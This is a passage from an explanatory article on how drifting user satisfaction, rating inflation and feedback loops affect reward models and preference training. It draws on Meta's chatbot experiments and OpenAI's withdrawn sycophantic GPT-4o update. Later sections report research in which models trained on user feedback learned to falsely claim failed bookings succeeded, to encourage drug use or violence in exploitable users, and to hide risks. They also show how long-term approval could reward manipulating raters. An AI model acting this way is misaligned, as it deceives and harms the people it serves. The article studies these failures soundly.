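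What people wanted from AI changed much less. The researchers showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, and 92 per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This figure may overstate how stable the preferences were, because it is easy to agree with one's own words. Grading can also change while preferences stay the same. Someone who asked for accurate, concise answers in 2023 may still want them in 2025 but expect far more accuracy.

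Surveys of users could help separate these changes, but few seem to repeat the same satisfaction question over several years. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 AI users once, in late 2025, mostly through technology forums. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a 5-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. ChatGPT's average rating could therefore fall if more of its new users came from competitors. A single survey can't show whether anyone's satisfaction has changed, and comparing long-standing users with newer ones could mislead because dissatisfied people tend to leave.

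For example, suppose ten people try a chatbot, and five rate it 4 out of 5 while the others rate it 2. The average is 3. If three of the dissatisfied users leave, the average rises to about 3.4, although nobody has changed their mind. The paid participants in the month-long trial had a reason to keep rating a chatbot they had tired of, but ordinary users can stop. A product's average rating could therefore stay level or rise while most people's satisfaction with it falls.

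The survey also suggests that one company's progress could lower another's ratings. About 82 per cent of respondents used at least two AI products. When one product improves, people may raise their reference point and become less satisfied with the others. Most respondents were heavy users, so this effect may be weaker among people who know only one chatbot.

### Whether satisfaction lags behind capability

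In *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025) argue that people quickly come to expect each new capability, so satisfaction grows much more slowly than capability. They describe this growth as logarithmic and predict a lasting and growing "satisfaction gap". In their account, people are excited at first, then gain less from each improvement and then settle down, with occasional revivals of enthusiasm.

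A simple way to write a logarithmic path is

u = b × ln(C)

where u is satisfaction, C is capability and b is a constant. If b is 10, raising capability from 1 to 2 adds 6.9 points of satisfaction. The next 6.9 points require an increase from 2 to 4, and the next an increase from 4 to 8.

In this equation, however, satisfaction with an unchanged model stays constant. The equation therefore describes diminishing returns, not hedonic adaptation, which requires satisfaction with an unchanged model to shift as people get used to it. The month-long trial found signs of adaptation in ratings of how engaging a chatbot was, but ratings of the cold versions rose instead of falling. Helpfulness is closer to what people usually mean by capability, and the gap in helpfulness between warm and cold versions did not change significantly.

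Arena's figures don't settle the question either. The share of "both bad" votes fell by about a third after o1 and then by another quarter, so people were still becoming less dissatisfied. The slower second fall isn't clear evidence for the prediction, because it covers a different period and different models, and because a percentage that can't go below zero must eventually flatten out, whatever people feel.

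The size of any satisfaction gap also depends on how one measures capability. Satisfaction that lags far behind the computing power used to train a model can form a straight line when plotted against the number of times that computing power has doubled, and the gap then disappears. Whether people adapt to AI is easier to test, because if they do, someone who rates the same saved answers a year later will find them less satisfying.

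## Which kinds of drift reach the reward model

If people find the same saved answers less satisfying a year later, this affects training only if it changes what the reward model learns. Some kinds of drift cancel out when a person compares two answers, but others still reach the reward model. Much less of the drift cancels out with absolute ratings.

Researchers have proved that a uniform shift cancels. There seem to be no published derivations for the other kinds of drift, so the simple algebra below is mostly original. It shows what would happen if people behaved as the formulas assume, not what anyone has observed.

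### A shift in both scores

Suppose a rater becomes more generous and adds c points to every answer. If the rater judges answers a and b together, the extra points cancel:

(r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b)

Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, its predictions stay the same. Stricter grading cancels in the same way, with a negative c.

The shift can even differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper includes a proof that adding an amount to the rewards that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the language model that training would ideally produce. Raters could therefore become kinder about poems and harsher about tax advice without affecting what a model learns. Son, Bankes and colleagues note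 a similar result in *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2025) for a version of the formula in which rewards change over time.

This also means that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that, for InstructGPT, OpenAI added a constant so that answers written by its labellers scored zero on average. Scores for different kinds of prompt may not be comparable. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), scores can be meaningfully compared only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If people compared poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the scores wouldn't show whether the poems were better than the recipes.

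Because this drift cancels out, comparisons can hide a fall in satisfaction. Suppose people become so used to a chatbot that their satisfaction with one answer falls from 80 to 60, and with another from 70 to 50. They still choose the first, so their choice gives the reward model no information about the drop. In a related result, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *KTO* that two sets of rewards can predict the same choices and lead to the same ideal language model, yet imply different levels of satisfaction.

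A shift in ratings cancels out of a comparison only if it affects both answers equally. Some developers build comparisons from separate ratings, as UltraFeedback did. Suppose answer A gets 3.9 stars in January and answer B gets 4.1 in December, after ratings have inflated by 0.4. Answer B wins, although it would have received only 3.7 in January.

### A stretched or compressed scale

If all scores are k times as far apart, the better answer still scores higher, but its lead becomes k times as large. The table applies this to the two answers about a wine stain, where the short one led by 0.8.

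| k | Gap in reward | Raters expected to choose the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 77% |

Rescaling has this effect if people first score each answer in their heads, with some random error, and then pick the higher score. If they simply pick the answer they find more satisfying, it doesn't matter how they would turn that satisfaction into a number, unless the developer also asks how much better the winner is. Desensitisation, by contrast, shrinks the differences in satisfaction themselves, so people choose less consistently even if they never think about scores.

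The size of the lead affects how strongly training favours the better answer. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the ideal result as

P_new(y) = P_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where P_old(y) and P_new(y) are the probabilities that the model gives answer y before and after training, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Only r/β matters, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

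For example, suppose a model can give only two answers, is equally likely to give either at first, and has a β of 0.5. A reward gap of 0.8 would lead it to give the better answer 83 per cent of the time. A gap of 0.4 would lower that to 69 per cent. A compressed scale therefore makes training change the model less, but the change still favours the better answer.

### A moving reference point

In Frederick and Loewenstein's simple formula, satisfaction is the quality of an experience minus the person's reference point, or f − h. A higher reference point lowers satisfaction with both answers equally, so it cancels:

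(f(a) − h) − (f(b) − h) = f(a) − f(b)

This no longer works if people feel losses more strongly than gains. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this pattern in experiments with monetary gambles. Ethayarajh and colleagues give their formula, which in the notation used here is

v = (f − h)^0.88 if f is at least h

v = −2.25 × (h − f)^0.88 if f is below h

The number 2.25 makes losses count more than gains, and the exponent 0.88 makes each further point of gain or loss count slightly less. Both are medians, and individual values vary. The table shows how far apart answers of quality 7 and 5 seem as the reference point rises.

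| Reference point | Difference if satisfaction is f − h | Difference if losses count 2.25 times | Difference with the full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.63 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.5 | 3.67 |

Both answers are better than the person expects when the reference point is 4, but both are disappointing when it is 8, especially the worse one. The reward model would learn a larger gap between the answers in the second case, although they haven't changed.

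A moving reference point can also reverse a choice if people judge different qualities separately. Suppose answer a scores 7 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, while answer b scores 5 and 7. The person's reference point starts at 4 for both qualities. Leaving out the exponent, a is worth 3 + 0 = 3 and b is worth 1 + 3 = 4, so the person chooses b.

The person then gets used to accurate answers, and the reference point for accuracy rises to 7. Answer a is now worth 0 + 0 = 0. Answer b is worth −2.25 × 2 + 3 = −1.5, because its lower accuracy now counts as a loss, so the person chooses a. If losses and gains counted equally, both answers would have lost 3 points and the person would still choose b.

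It is unclear how large these effects are in practice. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the formula for how people value gambles almost certainly differs from the one for how they judge text. Raters may also judge the two answers mostly against each other rather than against what they are used to.

### Getting used to one feature

Adaptation does not cancel when people get used to something that only one of the answers has. Suppose answer a is warm and answer b is not. If w is the extra satisfaction that warmth gives at time t, the difference between them is

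(q(a) + w_t) − q(b) = q(a) − q(b) + w_t

where q is the satisfaction that comes from everything else. As people get used to warmth, w shrinks and the comparison changes with it.

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm chatbots' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points to 4. A reward model that learned the first figure would overstate the final lead by a factor of 2.75. Collecting more first impressions would only make the estimate of the initial lead more precise. Ratings spread evenly over the month would be better, but the average lead was 7.4 points, still about 1.85 times the final one.

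These ratios assume that a lead in ratings translates directly into a lead in reward, although participants scored one chatbot at a time and never compared two. The ratios also group together versions that people liked to different degrees. Participants preferred moderately warm chatbots to very warm ones, so a reward model that learned only "warmer is better" would be wrong about how much warmth people like, as well as about how their preferences change over time. Still, Kirk and colleagues draw the same general conclusion, that short-term preferences overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour.

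A developer can't detect this error from the comparisons alone. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) study annotators who favour a feature, such as length, regardless of quality. They prove that comparisons can show how much more one annotator favours the feature than another does, but not how much they all favour it. If everyone chooses warm answers, the comparisons look the same whether warmth makes answers better or everyone shares a bias towards it.

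The same proof applies to changes over time if January's raters count as one annotator and June's as another. If both groups judged some of the same pairs, a developer could measure from their choices how much the appeal of warmth had changed. The developer would still have to decide how much appeal warmth ought to have, and so whether to train for someone's first conversation or their twentieth.

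Ferrara and colleagues also tested whether a model learns a bias that its annotators share. They added signatures to the answers in an existing dataset and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour certain kinds of name. The language model was equally likely to use either kind at first, but after ordinary DPO training it used the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96. The bias was artificial and constant, so this is not evidence of drift, but it shows that using comparisons does not protect against a preference that most raters share.

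A change in the mix of users can also reach the reward model if the groups differ in taste, though differences in generosity cancel. Suppose 80 per cent of experienced users choose the short answer about the wine stain, compared with 30 per cent of new users. If the share of new users rises from 20 to 60 per cent and nobody's preferences change, the short answer's share of the votes falls from 70 to 50 per cent, and its lead in reward falls from about 0.85 to zero.

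### When a rating depends on its date

When people rate answers one at a time, a shift in their grading doesn't cancel out as it can when they compare two answers. This matters most when a developer's models change at the same time as people's grading.

Suppose a developer collects star ratings for version 1 of a chatbot in January and for version 2 in December. The two are equally good, but version 2's answers average 250 words, compared with 150 for version 1. By December, people have become more generous by 0.4 stars.

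| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 150 words | 4.2 | 4.6 (not collected) |
| Version 2, 250 words | 4.2 (not collected) | 4.6 |

The developer then trains a reward model to predict the star rating from the text. The text doesn't include the date, so the model can't learn that December's raters were more generous, but it can learn that longer answers got more stars. If length is the only difference it can use, it will predict 0.4 more stars for every extra 100 words.

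The error is smaller if the versions overlap in length. Suppose the answers from each version vary by a standard deviation of 50 words around their average. Each version's average is also 50 words from the overall average of 200. In a simple linear regression, the share of the 0.4 stars credited to length would be

50² / (50² + 50²) = 0.5

The regression would therefore add 0.2 stars per 100 words. A reward model based on a language model could probably recover more of the difference from other habits. For example, if version 2 often opened with a compliment, the reward model might attribute some of the difference to compliments.

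The error can also hide a real decline. If version 2 were 0.1 stars worse than version 1, it would still appear 0.3 stars better. If people had instead become 0.4 stars stricter, the reward model would learn to penalise length. None of this would happen if the same people compared both versions side by side in December, because any change in their standards would apply to both.

This example is hypothetical, but reward models seem prone to this kind of mistake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to make them longer, more like a list, more full of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with a reward model's.

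The training data may explain part of this. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models learned general rules from such imbalances. They studied comparisons and did not look at when people made them, so their results don't show that drift caused the imbalances. But a reward model that exaggerates a slight preference for jargon could plausibly also exaggerate a spurious difference of 0.4 stars.

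### When most ratings are perfect

Rating inflation also removes information once scores reach the top of the scale, because ratings can't rank two answers that both have perfect scores. If a share p of ratings are perfect and the ratings are independent, the chance that two answers both get a perfect score is p².

On the freelancing site that Filippas and colleagues studied, the share of perfect ratings rose from 33 to 85 per cent. If ratings of AI answers followed the same path, the share of pairs with two perfect scores would rise from 11 per cent (0.33²) to 72 per cent (0.85²). A developer who turned ratings into comparisons would have to discard those pairs or call them ties. At most 891 of every 1,000 pairs would have a winner before the inflation, and at most 278 after it.

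Ratings of two answers to the same prompt are unlikely to be independent, since an easy question may earn both a perfect score. If 85 per cent of ratings are perfect, the share of pairs with two perfect scores could be from 70 to 85 per cent, so the loss of information would be severe in any case. If 33 per cent are perfect, the share could be from zero to 33 per cent. There is no evidence that ratings of AI have inflated this much, and these figures come from a market where people had stronger reasons to be generous.

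Thumbs-up ratings lose information in a similar way. Suppose 50 per cent of users would give answer A a thumbs-up and 73 per cent would give answer B a thumbs-up. In the logistic formula, these figures correspond to scores of 0 and 1. If users become more generous and both scores rise by 2, the percentages become 88 and 95. The scores still differ by 1, but the thumbs-up rates now differ by only 7 percentage points, down from 23.

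A developer who uses the predicted probability of a thumbs-up as the reward would therefore see a much smaller difference between the answers. Using the underlying score would avoid this if the shift was uniform, but the developer would need more data to estimate the score accurately because so few ratings would be thumbs-down.

### What subtracting the average removes

Many training algorithms adjust the rewards before using them, which removes some kinds of drift. One example is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which appears in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes it as widely used for training reasoning models. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each one:

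advantage = (reward − average reward for the prompt) / standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others become less likely. Adding the same constant to every reward raises the average by that constant, so the advantages stay the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages either, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) points out. A uniform shift or stretch in the reward model's scores therefore has no effect on GRPO in this form.

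But the error in the example of the two versions can still affect it. Suppose the language model writes four equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model adds 0.2 stars for every extra 50 words. In the second column of rewards, every answer gets another 0.4 stars.

| Length in words | Reward | Reward with 0.4 added | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
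| 150 | 4.2 | 4.6 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 200 | 4.4 | 4.8 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| 250 | 4.6 | 5.0 | +0.3 | +1.34 |

Subtracting the average removes the 0.4 stars that all four answers share, but not the credit for length, which differs between them. Training will therefore favour the longest answer even though all four are equally good. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) makes the first point, that adding a constant to every reward changes the group's average but not each reward's distance from it.

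Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small error a large effect when the answers are otherwise equally good. If the reward model credited 50 words with only 0.02 stars, the rewards would differ by a tenth as much, but the advantages would be the same. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* leaves out the division because it can amplify small differences in reward, and *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) notes that some other versions of GRPO leave it out too. Without the division, a stretch in the scale affects training again, so developers have to choose between the two problems.

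### The reference point in KTO

Some methods learn from absolute judgements without a separate reward model. The best known is probably Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues based on Tversky and Kahneman's work. It needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also has a reference point, which might suggest that it accounts for people's changing standards.

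KTO first calculates how much more likely training has made an answer:

r = ln(P_new(y) / P_old(y))

It compares this number with a reference point z, which is the average of r over the answers the language model would give. Training maximizes σ(β(r − z)) for good answers and σ(β(z − r)) for bad ones. The number β controls how quickly the curve flattens out.

Suppose β is 0.1, r is 15 and z is 5. The value of a good answer is then σ(1) = 0.73. If training raises r to 20 and z to 10, the value is still 0.73. The model makes progress only by learning what distinguishes good answers. Calculating z exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from each small batch of training data by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts.

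KTO's reference point, z, therefore depends on the language model rather than the rater. If a user's own reference point rose from 5 to 7 over a year, an answer of quality 6 would earn a thumbs-up in January and a thumbs-down in December. Because z doesn't reflect this change, KTO would treat the two labels as conflicting opinions about the same answer.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people's reference points probably give too much weight to answers they have recently judged, and leave open which reference point would describe people best. They have evidence that their own reference point, z, helps with training. Removing it lowered a model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 53.5 to 49.5 per cent. But this is weak evidence that z resembles anything in a rater's mind.

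When labels conflict, the amount of data from each period can decide the outcome. Suppose 600 older judgements favour a warm answer over a plain one, and 400 newer judgements favour the plain one. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that in certain cases like this, KTO's ideal solution follows the majority if it weights good and bad labels equally. The model would then always give the warm answer, although people had stopped preferring it.

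Inflation can also change the labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest converting scores to labels with a cut-off. If the cut-off is 4 stars and ratings inflate by 0.4, an answer that would have received 3.8 stars now gets 4.2 and counts as good. KTO can give bad labels more weight when they become rare. With 85 per cent good labels, the recommended settings would make each bad label count about 4 to 6 times as much as a good one. This restores the balance between good and bad labels, but the answer that inflation pushed over the cut-off still counts as good.

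## What happens when a model is trained on drifting approval

A developer who regularly retrains a model on user ratings creates a loop. Users rate the current model, the developer trains a new reward model on those ratings, and the next version gives users more of what they rated highly. Users then get used to that version, which changes how they rate it in the next round.

### When more is never enough

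Suppose approval is f − h, where f is the amount of some pleasing quality, such as warmth, and h is the amount people are used to. The reference point h starts at 0 and moves halfway to f after each round. To keep approval at 1, the developer has to make each version warmer than the last.

| Round | Reference point, if f keeps rising | f needed for an approval of 1 | Approval if f stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
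| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.125 |

Slower adaptation slows this rise but doesn't stop it. If people adapted only 5 per cent of the way each round, f would have to rise by 0.05 a round and would double after 20 rounds. That would be welcome if f were accuracy but a problem if f were flattery, because a model can add any amount of flattery without becoming more useful.

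The example assumes that the developer aims for a fixed level of approval, for instance by releasing only models that regain last year's share of thumbs-up. Reinforcement learning instead maximizes the reward within the limits the developer sets. In this formula, an extra unit of warmth adds one unit of approval regardless of what people are used to, so adaptation doesn't make the algorithm add warmth faster.

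Warmth could still rise every round, even if people never got used to it, if the developer trains each new model from the previous one and each round adds the same amount of warmth. If people did get used to it, the increase would be harder to notice, because approval would stay level while the model became steadily warmer. No one seems to have published measurements of this loop in a real product.

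### When the loop stops

Pairwise comparisons remove the shared reference point, so a developer who relies on them has no falling approval score to try to raise. But training will keep making the model warmer for as long as raters choose the warmer answer. They stop choosing it either because warmth has lost its appeal or because the answers have become too warm. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found signs of both.

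A simple formula for the value of warmth m is

value = w × m − m²

where w is how much a person enjoys warmth and m² is the cost of overdoing it. The value is highest when m is w/2. Suppose w is 10 for a new user and 4 for an experienced one.

| Warmth | Value to a new user | Value to an experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | −5 |
| 6 | 24 | −12 |

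Comparisons by new users would lead the developer to choose a warmth of 5. If the same people judged the next version after getting used to this one, they would prefer a warmth of 4 over 5, and later 2 over 4, so the loop would correct itself.

If the developer recruited new raters for every round, they would choose a warmth level of 5 each time, and the reward model would predict their choices correctly. Experienced users would be left with a model they liked less than one with no warmth. The ratings would be perfectly stable, so the developer would have no warning.

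Real data usually comes from a mixture of people. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give a formula for annotators whose judgements depend on their state of mind, such as stress, in which the reward model learns the average of the choices people make in each state. This is a hypothesis without measurements, but the same formula applies to people at different stages of getting used to a chatbot. A model trained on feedback from a fast-growing product, with many new users, would therefore tend to learn from first impressions.

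### Training on hearts

Meta tested the effects of training a chatbot on user approval, measured by "Love" reactions. Han and colleagues first checked whether their reward model could predict how many Love reactions a new chatbot would receive. They had ten past versions answer the same 10,000 prompts. The reward model's average predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love reactions in live tests.

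That is very high, but the researchers had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. A model trained to raise the prediction can exploit errors in the prediction. The experiment with different weights on hearts was therefore a harder test, and the predictions at least got the direction right.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
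|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28 per cent gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The gain came with a 16 per cent fall in helpfulness, as scored by another reward model. The rate of safety violations on a set of test prompts rose from 11.4 to about 12.7 per cent.

The chatbots trained on hearts learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. These chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row. Han and colleagues warn that, used alone, their reward model would give too much weight to "a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone". The model also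 distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers.

None of this required drift, because the chatbot exploited a fixed association between farewells and hearts. The researchers don't report how long the live test lasted or whether they followed users afterwards, so the result can't show whether users tired of the cheerful tone.

The reward model was tested on conversations that took place after all of its training data. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the message with the heart higher about 85 per cent of the time. The kinds of message that earned hearts had apparently not changed much. But this test measures only the order of the scores, so it would miss a general change in how freely people left hearts.

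### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series of updates at Meta, covering 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the model mainly on annotators' comparisons, aiming to make people use it more. After the public launch in July 2024, the researchers tested eight new versions for a week each against the version then in use, and seven increased use. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in "breadth", which reflects how many people were active, and 19.4 per cent in "depth", which reflects how much active people used it.

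A week is probably too short to show whether such gains last. If the appeal of warmth faded at the rate that fits the month-long trial, an 11-point lead would still be about 8 points after seven daily conversations. Each new version could also benefit from its own novelty. Eight updates that each raised use by 4 per cent in a week-long test would seem to add up to a gain of 37 per cent, but if half of each gain later faded, the total would be 17 per cent. Nie and colleagues report that use did grow strongly overall, but they don't attribute all the growth to the updates.

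The twelfth version was a failure. On conversations from ordinary users, the reward model rated its answers above those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent. Yet breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. The chatbot also began to use far more emojis. The researchers concluded that they had trained the model too hard against an imperfect reward model, and they now treat anything above 65 per cent as a warning. This was over-optimisation, in which a model's scores rise without a matching improvement in what they are supposed to measure. It can happen even when people's tastes stay the same.

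Nie and colleagues also decided not to use predicted thumbs-up directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "have a good night" are common, but not after useful clarifying questions earlier on. Meta had much the same problems with hearts.

A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices 72.5 per cent of the time for the September batch, but only 56 to 58 per cent for the next three batches. This drop looks like drift at first, because the annotators might have changed their minds about what makes a good answer.

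But a reward model trained on all four batches was right about 74 or 75 per cent of the time on each. If annotators had reversed their judgements of similar answers, a single model should have been less accurate on either the old choices or the new ones. More likely, the later batches contained new kinds of conversations and answers, although the model might also have used style to distinguish the periods. Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of conflict between batches to their consistent annotation guidelines.

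### What went wrong with GPT-4o

The best-known failure of training on approval is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update combined several changes, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher training data. Each looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

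Before the release, some expert testers on OpenAI's staff thought the model felt slightly off. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to trust the users' reactions.

The fault seems to have been flattery of fixed tastes, not drift. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that people's standards had moved. Even a slight and constant preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose 55 per cent of raters choose an agreeable answer over a candid one, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If a model is equally likely to give either answer at first, and the penalty for changing it is weak (a β of 0.1), the ideal result of training is

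σ(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.88

The model would give the agreeable answer 88 per cent of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops a theory of how training amplifies a bias in preference data this way.

In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with a feature whose appeal fades, as warmth's did in the month-long trial, but would help less with flattery that people continue to enjoy.

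### Approval of advice that may weaken judgement

People may also approve of conversations that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. In one common pattern, users asked for messages to send to a romantic partner and apparently sent them word for word.

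The researchers used AI models to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these effects. Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample from December 2025, the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations.

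These ratings show that users don't generally mark such conversations down, so a developer who trained on thumbs ratings alone would have little protection against these conversations. The ratings don't prove that people prefer such answers, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Risky conversations also became more common in the rated data during the year, especially from about June 2025. People may have grown more willing to hand over decisions, or the mix of conversations being rated may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer failures to complain about, so personal conversations could make up a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, but they found that a shift towards riskier topics didn't fully explain the rise, because the rate also increased within those topics.

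A reward model needn't copy all of the users' bias. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 artificial prompts designed to invite risky replies. Claude wrote 32 answers to each prompt. Using the reward model to pick from more answers did not much change the share of risky ones, so it neither strongly rewarded the problem nor corrected it.

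### Changing the rater instead of the answer

If approval is f − h, an assistant can raise it by improving its answers or by lowering people's expectations. This matters when a developer rewards total approval over several rounds. Suppose the assistant can divide 4 points of quality among four rounds in any way, and the reference point again starts at 0 and moves halfway to f each time.

| Quality in each round | Approval in each round | Total approval |
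|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, −2, −1, −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.875 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 |

The total is highest when the assistant is useless until the last round. Training for long-term approval could therefore reward a model for keeping expectations low. Training that scores one answer at a time, as Meta's did, does not create this incentive. The example is only arithmetic, and real users might leave after the first bad answer.

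In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to influence the people rating it. They trained a small Llama model through repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In the setting that comes closest to a model changing its rater, a simulated user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a good experience and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

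In their other settings, the model exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would reward it for this. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Average ratings would be unlikely to reveal a problem that affects so few users.

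The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful examples stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

These experiments show that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects real products. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training became unstable when the researchers tried up to ten. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues that did involve real people, where training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

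The conversations Sharma and colleagues studied provide some evidence from ordinary use. When a conversation risked distorting someone's beliefs, the user typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average even when they showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They did so much less often when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, probably because many of these users expressed regret. Approval can therefore stay high while a rater changes for the worse, at least until the rater notices. These ratings are not evidence that training taught Claude to cause the change.

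Some influence is welcome, as when a good music teacher changes what a student enjoys, so removing every incentive to influence people would not fully solve the problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines the difficulty of deciding what an AI system should aim for when people's preferences can legitimately change. Counting only approval after the change rewards the system for making people easier to please, but if only their earlier preferences count, the system may hold them to tastes they have outgrown.

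### Retraining the reward model

Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements can reduce over-optimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training with small language models. In each round, the latest model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained another reward model on new judgements of those answers. A larger, fixed AI model replaced human raters, so the researchers could measure how well each reward model matched the "true" preferences.

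In the first round, heavy training eventually made the answers score much worse on the fixed model, even as their scores from the reward model rose. This gap tended to narrow in later rounds. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Starting each round of retraining from the same original model was the most reliable approach, since a model that had already gone wrong was hard to repair. This should also help limit the steady rise in warmth described earlier, because each round's increase would no longer build on the last.

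Combining the judgements from every round worked better than using only the latest ones, but this may depend on the rater's tastes staying the same, as they did in the experiment. Suppose the share of people who prefer the warmer answer falls from 80 per cent in the first round to 70, 60 and then 50 per cent. The latest data would show no preference for warmth, while the combined data would show 65 per cent in favour of it. Keeping the old judgements gives the developer four times as much data, but some of it describes tastes that people no longer have. An experiment with an unchanging rater can't show when the outdated judgements do more harm than the extra data does good.

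## Collecting ratings that drift less

Developers could more easily decide how long to keep old ratings if the ratings drifted less or the drift were easier to see. Both depend on how developers collect the ratings. Much of the evidence comes from a freelancing site and tests of computer-generated speech, with less from chatbots.

### Describing each score in words

Words may hold their meaning better than numerical scores, which tell you little once everyone gives 5s. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) reports a randomised trial on the freelancing site that Filippas and colleagues studied. For 90 days, the site added one question to the private part of its feedback form and randomly assigned each employer a wording, including the four below. The averages run from 0 for the worst option to 5 for the best.

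| Question | Options, from worst to best | Average |
|---|---|---|
| How would you rate this freelancer overall? | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.59 |
| The same question | Terrible, mediocre, good, great, phenomenal, best possible freelancer | 3.65 |
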